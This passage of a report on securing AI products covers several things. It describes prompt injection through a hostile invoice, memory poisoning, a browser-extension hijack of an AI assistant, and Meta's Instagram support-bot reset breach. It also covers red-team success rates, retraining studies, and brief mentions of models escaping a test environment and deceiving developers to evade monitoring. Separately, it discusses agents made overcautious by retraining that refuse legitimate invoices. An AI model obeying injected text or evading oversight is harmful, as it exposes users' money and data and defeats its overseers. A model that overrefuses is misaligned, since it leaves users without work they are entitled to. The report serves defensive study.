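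Much of this disagreement depends on how many fraudsters would switch to another product, and there is little good data on that. A provider could get some evidence by introducing a consent check in one country first and comparing reports of voice fraud there with reports elsewhere, including fraud through other products. If the total fell, the check would be preventing some fraud, not just sending criminals to a competitor. The result would be imprecise because few victims know which tool a caller used.

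A provider can judge each safeguard by how much it burdens honest users. Asking for the speaker's consent takes a parent recording her own voice about half a minute, so it seems worthwhile even if it stops only careless fraudsters. Refusing to undress real people in images affects almost no honest users. A strict filter on all typed text is much harder to justify for voice fraud, since it would refuse thousands of honest requests and still let through a fraudster's plausible plea for help.

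The argument for openness is strongest for features that rarely hurt people other than the user. A scammer could still use an invented audiobook voice, but it couldn't pass for the victim's brother. A provider could therefore offer invented voices to anyone with an email address and keep its strictest checks for copies of real people.

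## Defending the product against hacks

Consent checks, request filters and bans apply to people who use the product. The man who emailed Ruth a hostile invoice doesn't need to use it, because her assistant reads the invoice. To keep him out, a team has to consider everything the product reads and every system it can reach, including other companies' systems.

### What attackers are after

Security engineers usually divide security into three properties. *Confidentiality* means secrets stay secret, *integrity* means data and behaviour stay correct, and *availability* means the service works when people need it.

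*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on confidentiality that the firm Manifold Security demonstrated in July. Manifold found that any other extension in the user's browser could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant started certain built-in tasks on a click without checking that a person had clicked. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, the assistant read them silently.

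Ruth's invoice is an attack on integrity because it makes the assistant pay the wrong person. A slower version is *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker plants a false note in the memory an agent keeps between conversations. If the attacker plants a note that the landlord has changed banks, the assistant will send the rent to the attacker every month, and each payment will look like the one Ruth asked for.

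*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists "sloth attacks" as a threat to availability. These are inputs that slow a model down by making it do far more computation than usual. An overcautious agent may be even easier to stop. If Ruth's assistant stops paying her bills whenever an email looks hostile, anyone who can email her can block the payments.

### Break-ins that need no AI technique

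Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model, because the ordinary methods are cheaper and more reliable. The studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before many companies had agents that could spend money, so attackers' preferences may have changed since.

Suppose an engineer at Ruth's provider types his password into a fake login page. The attacker can now download every customer's voice recordings without writing any hidden instructions. Or suppose someone takes over the account of a volunteer who maintains a free package used in the provider's software, and publishes a malicious update. The provider's servers install it overnight. Attackers could also get in through other suppliers, such as the company that hosts the model or the one that stores the transcripts.

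AI products need the same defences as other software. Staff log in with a second factor such as a security key, access tokens expire and cover only one job, and engineers review updates to outside packages before installing them. But an AI product gives a thief more to take. Someone who logs in as Ruth, for example, can have her assistant search years of her email. And the token that let a coding agent delete PocketOS's database was stored in an unrelated file, where a human intruder could have found it just as easily.

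A team that spends its whole security budget on prompt injection could therefore still lose everything to one stolen password.

### Why prompt injection works

The usual fixes for hacks don't work well against prompt injection. One such fix reliably stops a website's database from running commands that a visitor typed into a form. Programmers send their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

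A language model has no such separation. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent's model receives at each step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier actions, and whatever its tools have returned. All of this reaches the model as one stream of text, from which it produces the next action. The agent carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Once Ruth's assistant has opened the hostile invoice, the hidden line is in the same text as her request and stays there for every later step.

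Developers put markers around the different parts of the model's input and train the model to give the user's words priority. But the markers are also part of the text, and one published attack imitates them. The model learns this priority in training, and it can fail to apply it to wording that the training didn't cover.

The assistant also shouldn't ignore everything in an email that reads like an instruction. A genuine invoice includes instructions to pay a certain amount into a certain account by a certain date, and Ruth wants the assistant to follow them. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the model can simply refuse, but in an injection the user is Ruth, who still needs her task done. The model has to disregard the hostile line and use the rest of the email to finish the task, because stopping would protect her £500 but leave her bills unpaid.

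Hijacking is more dangerous with agents because they can act as well as give bad answers. Agents are also harder to test. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent combines tools, data sources and sometimes other agents while it works, so the combination that goes wrong may never have existed during testing. A harmless-looking request can also turn into an attack several steps later, after the agent has read hostile content. Published vulnerabilities of this kind already affect widely used products, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot.

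### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

One of the largest known hacks of an AI product in 2026 needed very little skill. Meta had given Instagram an AI support assistant that could email password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have checked whether the address a person gave matched the one on file. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the address the person gave without checking. A stranger could therefore get the link for someone else's account, set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

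According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that instructions had been spreading on the messaging service Telegram by the time Meta discovered the breach. The timing suggests that the publicity may have alerted Meta, though the company hasn't explained how it found out.

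The attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also took short account names, which they claimed could sell for more than half a million dollars in total. Allmendinger and colleagues list the retailer Sephora and everyday users among the victims. All three security properties failed at once, since the attackers could read private messages, post in the owner's name and lock the owner out. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at.

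Meta told Maine that the hack affected 20,225 people in total. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treats this as a minimum. But in its letter to Nebraska, Meta called its count of 37 people there an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the true total is probably somewhat lower than 20,225.

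Meta says it switched off the assistant on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled every outstanding reset link. It then required a security check before anyone could log in to the affected accounts. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing account recovery on its other platforms. Whittaker notes that, according to some reports, the hacks were still going on a few days later.

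People disagree about what went wrong. Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly" and said the bug was in "a separate code path". Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares AI support bots to human support staff, because a persuasive caller can talk them into handing over an account too. Willison (2026), a programmer, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could give away an account in one go.

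Goldin's comparison would suggest training the bot to be more suspicious. That might have helped, but a check in ordinary code would have been much better, because no amount of persuasion changes whether two email addresses match. Meta's defence of the tool is also too generous to the product as a whole, which gave thousands of accounts to strangers. (The attackers used a feature open to everyone, which resembles misuse, but they turned it against the product's own users, so this was a hack.)

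A strict address check would block people who need help because they have lost their old email account, so they would need another way to prove who they are. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that says recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks, which is presumably why Meta wanted a bot to handle recovery.

### Threat modelling

In *threat modelling*, a team writes down who might attack the product, what they want, where they can get text or data into it, and what they could reach from there. In the threat model that He and colleagues use to test AI agents, the attacker can plant text in anything the agent fetches, can try repeatedly while watching the results, and knows how the defence works. The attacker can't change the developer's instructions, the user's request or the model itself.

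Developers have good reason to assume that the attacker knows the defence. He can practise on his own assistant, and a defence that depends on secrecy stops working for every customer on the day it leaks.

For Ruth's assistant, the list of entry points would include emails, attachments, calendar invitations, the names that payees choose for themselves, and the microphone, which also picks up the television. The team then traces where input from each entry point can go. A stranger's email goes to the mail reader, then to the model, and the model can call the payment function. This gives a stranger a path to Ruth's money, so the product needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model's good judgement.

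General awareness of a threat isn't enough to defend against it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Meta had warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" in its January 2026 annual report. The Instagram attacks began less than three months later. The warning was accurate, but it didn't identify the path the attacks used, from a stranger's chat message to a password reset. In its next filing, Meta changed the passage without adding anything about this kind of risk.

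### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. The PocketOS case showed why this limits accidents. It matters even more against attackers, who deliberately search for dangerous permissions that an erring agent would only occasionally find by accident.

The combination of permissions an agent has also matters. If Ruth's assistant can read her mail and send messages to anyone, a hostile email can make it forward her bank statements. An assistant that can read her mail but write only to her existing contacts is much harder to exploit this way. Similarly, if the assistant can pay only people Ruth has paid before, the payment fails even when the invoice deceives the model, because the attacker's account isn't on the list. Ruth then has to open the banking app to add a new plumber, which is a fairly small nuisance.

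Another mistake was letting the Instagram bot start a reset for any account, no matter who was asking, so a stranger could use the bot's authority. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. The fix is to give the bot only the permissions of the person it is talking to. Then it can't change an account until that person has proved the account is theirs.

### Separating trusted from untrusted input

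A team can't fully separate instructions from data inside the model, but it can partly separate them outside it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique called *spotlighting*, which sets untrusted input apart so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft combines this with more robust standing instructions and software that detects attacks. Spotlighting takes few resources and probably helps, but it still depends on the model not following instructions in the untrusted input.

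A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the email and has no tools. It can only fill in a form with an amount, a date and an account number, and ordinary code rejects anything else. The second model has the tools but receives only the form. The hidden line can still cause the first model to enter false details, such as a wrong amount, but it can't make the second model search Ruth's mailbox, because the form has no field for instructions.

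This works for bills because they are much alike, but a form helps less when the task is more open-ended. It works badly, for example, if Ruth tells her assistant to do whatever the landlord asks in his email, because the assistant then has to take instructions from the email.

### Confirmation and isolation

Asking Ruth to confirm a payment helps only if the confirmation message is accurate. If a hijacked model writes the message, it can describe a payment to the attacker as this month's rent. The bank's payment system should therefore write the message, using the name and account that will receive the money.

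The product also has to make sure that the answer really comes from the user. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting its built-in tasks, but another extension could fake the click. A fingerprint check on Ruth's phone would be harder to fake, because other software in the browser can't supply her fingerprint. Two-factor authentication gave Instagram users similar protection. The hackers who published the video of their method said it had failed on every account with two-factor authentication turned on, and according to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message would probably have blocked it.

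*Isolation* limits what an attacker can reach if other defences fail. The team can run the agent on a machine that holds no passwords or other customers' data, and let it connect only to the services it needs for its task. Each customer's session should start clean, so that a hostile email to Ruth can't affect what the assistant does for her neighbour. On a home computer, a browser profile with no other extensions would keep a rival extension away from the assistant.

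Isolation like this can fail, as OpenAI learned when its models got out of a closed test environment. It also makes an agent less useful, since much of an assistant's appeal is that it can see Ruth's mail, calendar and bank account together.

### Logs that show an attack

Successful attackers often try to hide the breach, so the team needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what to record when someone compromises an agent. Besides messages and tool calls, they recommend logging what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, which can reveal tampering. They also recommend logging how tasks pass between agents, which can reveal where a breach began.

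The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems keep logs and that the logs be retained for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which fields to log for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short. If someone plants a false note about the landlord's bank in January and the assistant first acts on it in August, the record of how the note got there may be gone.

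A person or program also has to check the logs. A simple alarm for any reset link sent to an address never before associated with the account would have flagged the Instagram attacks from the start. It would also have flagged legitimate users who had lost their old address, but a sudden rise in alarms would still have been reason to investigate well before the 44th day.

Detailed logs of an assistant like Ruth's contain her email and bank details, which makes the logs a target too. The experts warned about data leaking from incident reports and about attacks on the reporting systems. The team should store the logs where the agent can't alter them, and keep the most sensitive contents only as long as an investigation would need them.

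### What outside testing has measured

*Red-teaming* means having people or programs attack a product on purpose, so that the team can find its weaknesses before hackers do. A team's own engineers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built the defences, but outside testers bring other ideas.

Several laboratories now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their models. Anthropic released a system card, a document describing a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and VentureBeat reported figures from it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives later figures, including results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

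| Model | Setting | Attempts or scenarios | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
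| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Attackers either never managed to hijack Opus 4.6 or did so fairly easily, depending on where the model worked and how many attempts they had, so a single percentage means very little without those details. The rows also come from different tests, so the fall from 57.1% to 0% doesn't measure how much the models improved. The two Gray Swan results are a fairer comparison, and they show progress.

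Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content, as the hostile invoice does.

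Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but by the rule of three the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if real attacks resembled the test. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't include.

Someone buying an AI product should therefore ask how many tries the testers had and whether they could adjust their attacks after seeing the results. The buyer may also want to ask whether the test covered the route by which strangers' text will reach the product, and whether the tested version had the same safeguards customers get.

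### Why patching a model is different

The team has to repair any weakness that a test or a real attack reveals. Meta's bug was in ordinary code, so a check that stops the system from sending a link to an unknown address blocks the attack, however the attacker words the request. Engineers can test that check without changing the rest of the system.

If the weakness is in the model rather than in a check that can be repaired, the team can retrain the model on the attack that worked. But the model may learn to resist that wording and still fail against a different one. Retraining may also make the model perform worse at its main task, much as a speech model retrained on names it got wrong can start getting other names wrong.

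A study published in November 2026 measured both problems. The researchers used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. They kept the injections that worked and retrained each model on them. One method had the model practise the tasks and rewarded it only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The other trained it to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks and recorded the success rate of the most successful one.

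In three of the four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's injections were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith looked like the better tool and produced larger collections. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

| Model and method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks finished before training | Ordinary tasks finished after training (RL-Hammer / PISmith) |
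|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 62% | 55% / 61% |
| Llama-8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 40% | 30% / 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 62% | 49% / 54% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40% | 15% / 16% |

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline claim that training on more attacks makes agents easier to hijack. With 40 tasks, each one changes the hijack rate by 2.5 percentage points, so only the first row shows a large difference (19 hijacked tasks against 11). On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size, 1,783 injections and 1,671, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of quantity. The study also compares the two training collections with each other, not with an untrained model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks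 had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so even the agent that was hijacked on 47.5% of them was probably safer than it had been before training.

Training a model on more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. One proposed explanation is that the tools that generate the attacks repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns the same reward for using it again in different words. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

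To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model identify the trick behind each injection and condensed the results into a list. They then scored how well the list explained attacks that the tools had never seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. This fits the explanation, although a language model also did the scoring.

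Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for tricks that aren't yet on the list, and its score reached about 0.6. It also trains the agent to consider whether an action serves the user's request before taking it. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, according to Zorz. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections over about 250 tries per task still broke up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The models are far smaller than those in commercial assistants, so the exact rates may not carry over.

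The last two columns of the table show the side effects of the ordinary repairs. Llama-8B finished 40% of ordinary tasks before learning by copying and about 16% afterward. He and colleagues suggest that a retrained agent may start to refuse or give up whenever a document contains something phrased as a command, as legitimate invoices nearly always do. Learning by reward usually did less damage, but it gives little guidance to an agent that ignores the attack and then stops too early, because that agent scores zero, the same as one that obeyed the attacker. These losses aren't inevitable, since the Qwen model trained with PIPETTE finished 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

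A team that finds a working injection should therefore start outside the model, where a fix is quicker and easier to verify. It can remove a permission, block new payees or switch off the mail reader the same afternoon. If the team then retrains the model, it should test the result on kinds of attack it left out of the training and on a large set of genuine invoices, including rudely worded ones. Ruth's bank, which only deploys the assistant, may not be able to retrain the model, but it can limit what the assistant is allowed to do with an account. The bank should also repeat its own tests whenever the provider changes the model, since an update that improves speech recognition could also change how the assistant responds to a stranger's email.

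## Assigning, reporting and disclosing an incident

When Ruth rings her bank about the missing £500, the person who answers can't tell whether the assistant misheard Ruth, a fraudster tricked her, or the assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email. A different team would normally handle each case.

Quality and safety engineers should own accidental failures, because they can reproduce the error, measure how often it happens and change the product. Misuse belongs to *trust and safety*, the staff who deal with abusive users. They can close a fraudster's account, keep his records for the police and help the people he harmed. The security team should own hacks, since it knows how to trace an intruder, close the way in and look for other victims. In a small company these teams may be three people, or one person with three sets of instructions. Whatever the company's size, somebody on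 duty at the weekend needs the authority to switch off a feature without waiting for a meeting.

The teams also need different information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security as protecting the system from hostile outsiders. When an ordinary computer system is hacked, the company running it is the victim, so the report describes the attacker and the weakness they used. When a company's own product causes harm by mishearing someone, the report has to describe the people it hurt. The OECD post on incident reporting warns against requiring the same kind of form for both. A security team needs details of the attack, but a form that demands them makes little sense when a robot has injured someone by accident.

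### When nobody knows the cause yet

The OECD post also calls for a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident, because it is often uncertain whether an incident reveals a vulnerability. For Ruth's complaint, the bank's phone staff would first try to stop the payment, which helps whatever the cause. An engineer would then compare the recording with the assistant's log.

- If Ruth said "Hale" and the transcript says "Hall", the engineer keeps the case.
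- If Ruth ordered the payment after a call from her "brother", trust and safety takes it, together with the bank's fraud staff.
- If she never asked for this payment and the assistant had just read a stranger's email, security takes it.
- If several customers have paid the same unfamiliar account, security and trust and safety look at it together, because one criminal may be behind all the payments.

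If the engineer still can't decide after a couple of hours, security should take the case provisionally. A false alarm wastes some of the security team's time, but mistaking an attack for an accident is worse, because the thefts continue and someone may publish the details or overwrite the evidence. Security shouldn't see every complaint first, though, because most will be accidents, and a team that spends its days on misheard names will be slow to notice a real attack.

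The team that has the case should keep it until another team accepts it, or nobody may work on the report for a week. Security should also be able to hand a case back. If the stranger's email was an honest magazine renewal, there is no attacker to trace, but someone must still fix the assistant's weakness. The trust and safety team and the security team may need to work on a jailbreak at the same time.

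Staff who take incident reports matter more than a company with good monitoring might expect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also recommends that companies record their own decisions, such as who approved a change and which safeguards they had documented. Without that record, an investigator may find the fault in the software but miss the decision that allowed it.

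For an agent, Pustozerova and colleagues would record the connected systems and the versions of the tools and models, in addition to the logs. The team has to do this early. If the provider updates the model on Sunday, an engineer who tries to reproduce Ruth's payment on Monday will be testing a different version.

Another difficulty for Ruth's bank is that it receives the complaint while the provider holds much of the evidence. Their contract should name a person to contact on each side and set a time limit for passing on a report. It should also require the provider to announce model changes, since a deployer that doesn't know about an update can't connect it with a sudden rise in complaints.

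### How carmakers divide the work

Carmakers have had a similar division for years, with a separate international standard for each part.

| Standard | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised in 2018) | An electrical or electronic system malfunctions | The braking computer fails and the car doesn't slow down |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A working system reaches its limits, or people misuse it in a foreseeable way | Low sun dazzles a camera, or a driver treats steering assistance as self-driving |
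| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Someone attacks the car's systems | An intruder sends false commands to the brakes |

The standards also call for different kinds of analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could stay in control. These ratings together determine how strict the development process must be. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for the conditions in which a working system becomes dangerous. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they judge how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is, given factors such as the time, skill and equipment an attacker would need.

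Two of these standards deal with what this report calls accidental failures, and the distinction between them is useful for AI products. If a server crashes halfway through a payment and sends it twice, it has malfunctioned, which is the kind of failure ISO 26262 addresses, and the fault needs to be repaired. When the assistant hears "Hall" for "Hale", the speech model has reached its limits without anything breaking. The remedy then is more testing in realistic conditions, and perhaps a narrower product.

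One weakness can fall under two standards. Suppose a car steers into the wrong lane because its camera misreads a road marking. ISO 21448 applies if the paint was worn, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone painted a false line to fool the car. The camera needs much the same improvement in both cases. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 therefore requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff.

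The carmakers' precedent is weakest for misuse. ISO 21448 covers inattentive drivers but not deliberate abuse, and none of the three standards requires a carmaker to stop a bank robber from escaping in its car. A carmaker has little control over a car it has sold. The provider of a voice feature usually runs the model on its own computers and sees each request, so people can reasonably expect more of it. A company that copied the carmakers' division exactly would have nobody assigned to deal with the fraudster who cloned the voice of Ruth's brother.

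### What outsiders can report, and for what reward

Outsiders find many weaknesses before the company does. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* tells them what to report and how, and a *bug bounty* also pays them for it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors. Of these, 40% offered bounties, 16% had an unpaid programme, 8% gave only a contact address and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI in their policies.

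The researchers then counted how often these policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI problem.

| Reported problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

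Although the numbers are small, it is fairly clear that the policies mostly accept reports of hacks and often leave out accidental failures and misuse. Someone would have a good chance of a reward for showing that an email could make Ruth's assistant send money, but might have nowhere to report that it confuses similar names or that its voice feature copies people's voices without their consent.

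Some of the vendors' reasons are sensible. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI argued that model problems are not separate faults it can fix directly. A company that paid for every report of a false statement would also receive an endless supply of reports, since anyone can get a chatbot to make a mistake. But a jailbreak can affect people outside the user's session, such as those who receive phishing emails it helped him write.

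A separate channel is a reasonable solution. Google had one for abuse, and eight vendors, including OpenAI, directed AI problems to a form or address outside the bounty programme, without a reward. Piao and colleagues don't argue that harmful content should count as a vulnerability, but they recommend that vendors at least collect reports of it and track the trend. They found that 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities, although discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they examined. (Those incidents come largely from the press, which misses many hacks.)

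Reports can also fail to reach the right company. If a researcher hijacks Ruth's assistant through a weakness in another company's model, the researcher may not know which company to tell, or even whose model it is. Piao and colleagues suggest that the vendor should either forward such reports or say publicly which AI services it relies on. A vendor should also promise not to sue people who test its product in good faith. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI made some such promise, compared with 18% of the rest.

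The study has two main limits. First, a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it in practice. For example, the coding company Cursor had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs on a user's machine, even though its policy had no AI rules. Second, the data end in August 2025. Many vendors had changed their policies in the previous two years, so the exact shares have probably changed since.

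### When to publish and when to wait

A company can usually publish a report of an accident as soon as it understands what happened and has removed personal details, since such reports rarely help criminals. Other companies can then test their own products for the same error.

The same flaw can be safe to publish in one setting and dangerous in another. The OECD post gives the example of a facial recognition system that fails to recognise people with certain features as human. Those people need to know about the flaw. But if the system runs home security cameras, a burglar might alter his face so that they don't recognise him as human. Whether to publish then depends on how easily he could alter it, how many people already know the method, how common the camera is, and whether other products contain the same parts.

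Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters how many attackers already know. Suppose publishing multiplies the number of attacks by *g*, and leads a share *p* of customers to protect themselves. The number of thefts then changes by a factor of

g × (1 − p)

and publishing helps only if this is below 1. Say that a hostile invoice is robbing five customers a week and the repair will take three weeks, so staying silent costs 15 thefts. If the company publishes the invoice, attacks might increase tenfold while half the customers switch off the mail reader. The factor is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and there are 75 thefts. If criminals have already shared the invoice widely, publishing it might increase attacks by only 10%. The factor is then 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and publishing nearly halves the thefts.

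The company can often do better by publishing a warning that doesn't reveal how the attack works. It could tell customers to switch off the mail reader until further notice, and leave out the wording that attackers use. If attacks rise by 20% because criminals guess what the problem is, and half the customers follow the advice, the factor is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. That would mean nine thefts over the three weeks, fewer than if the company said nothing. All these numbers are invented, and a real team would have to guess them, but it can at least ask which of the two effects is likely to be larger.

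Secrecy normally ends when the company has repaired the fault. Researchers often also set a deadline, because a company that can keep a fault secret forever has less reason to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, generally allows 90 days. Deadlines work less well for AI models, because a company may never fully stop a model from obeying hostile text. The company should still set a date for describing the weakness publicly, and by then it should have limited the damage in some other way, such as blocking payments to new accounts. It should also warn other companies privately before that date, since the same text may work on their models.

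Accident reports also need a quick check before publication. If the assistant pays an honest publisher because an email said "Renew today", criminals could learn from a full account that the assistant obeys emails. The engineer who writes the report should consider whether someone could cause the same event on purpose and, if so, send the draft to security. For misuse, it makes sense to describe how the fraud looks to a victim but leave out how the fraudster got past the consent check until the provider has improved it.

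### Legal deadlines

The law sets deadlines for only some incidents. These are three of the most relevant as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, after a serious incident | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive cases | Applies since 2 August 2026, but probably covers few systems yet |
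| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability | Warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms that host users' content, after a valid request from the person depicted | Removal of the intimate image within 48 hours | Applies since 19 May 2026 |

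The AI Act is the hardest to apply. It defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the duty to report these incidents as applicable since August for AI in certain regulated products. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define "high-risk", to 2 December 2027 for uses such as scoring job applicants and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

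According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Act will also not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that now sells a program for scoring job applicants therefore seems to have no duty under Article 73 yet. No court has tested this reading, so a provider should ask a lawyer before relying on it.

It still makes sense to prepare, because some of the reporting rules affect how a team works. Under *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a bank that waits ten days to pass on a complaint may use up most of the provider's time. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later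 evaluation of the causes. A team that wants to repair a fault at once should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for these reports.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, including apps, smartwatches and baby monitors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Its reporting duty also applies to products that were already on sale. Severe security incidents have the same two early deadlines, with a final report due a month after the second notice. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the company reports once, through an online platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response teams of the countries where the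 product is available.

A company can therefore meet its legal deadline while keeping the vulnerability from the public. In exceptional cases, the first national team can also delay sharing the report with the others. The delay may be wise, because a platform that collects details of unfixed vulnerabilities is an attractive target for hackers.

Suppose the provider of Ruth's assistant also sells its app in Ireland, and the same three payments happen there. The mishearing wouldn't trigger any of the deadlines in the table. Nor would the cloned voice, because the fraudster exploited no weakness in the software and a plea for help isn't an intimate image. The hostile invoice probably would, and the provider would have 24 hours from learning that someone had used it. A slow handover between teams could therefore break the law. (If an intruder obtains personal data, European data protection law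 also usually gives the company 72 hours to tell the regulator.)

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only one of the three aimed at misuse. It covers real intimate images as well as AI fakes, and the platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. A platform isn't liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith but risks a penalty for leaving an unlawful one up, so platforms may remove too much. The removal duty falls on the site that hosts the image, so the company whose generator made it may have no deadline.

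Some American states place further duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's law SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition, which New York has also adopted, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. It is therefore unclear whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify, although other developers would want to hear about such an event.

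### Who pays under the new EU liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the maker was careless.

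A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, which includes some of what the law calls misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. If Ruth's father lived in Ireland and took a dangerous dose on the assistant's advice, the provider could not escape liability just because it had sold the assistant to help with payments. A court might still decide that a clear warning or a refusal to answer was all he was entitled to expect.

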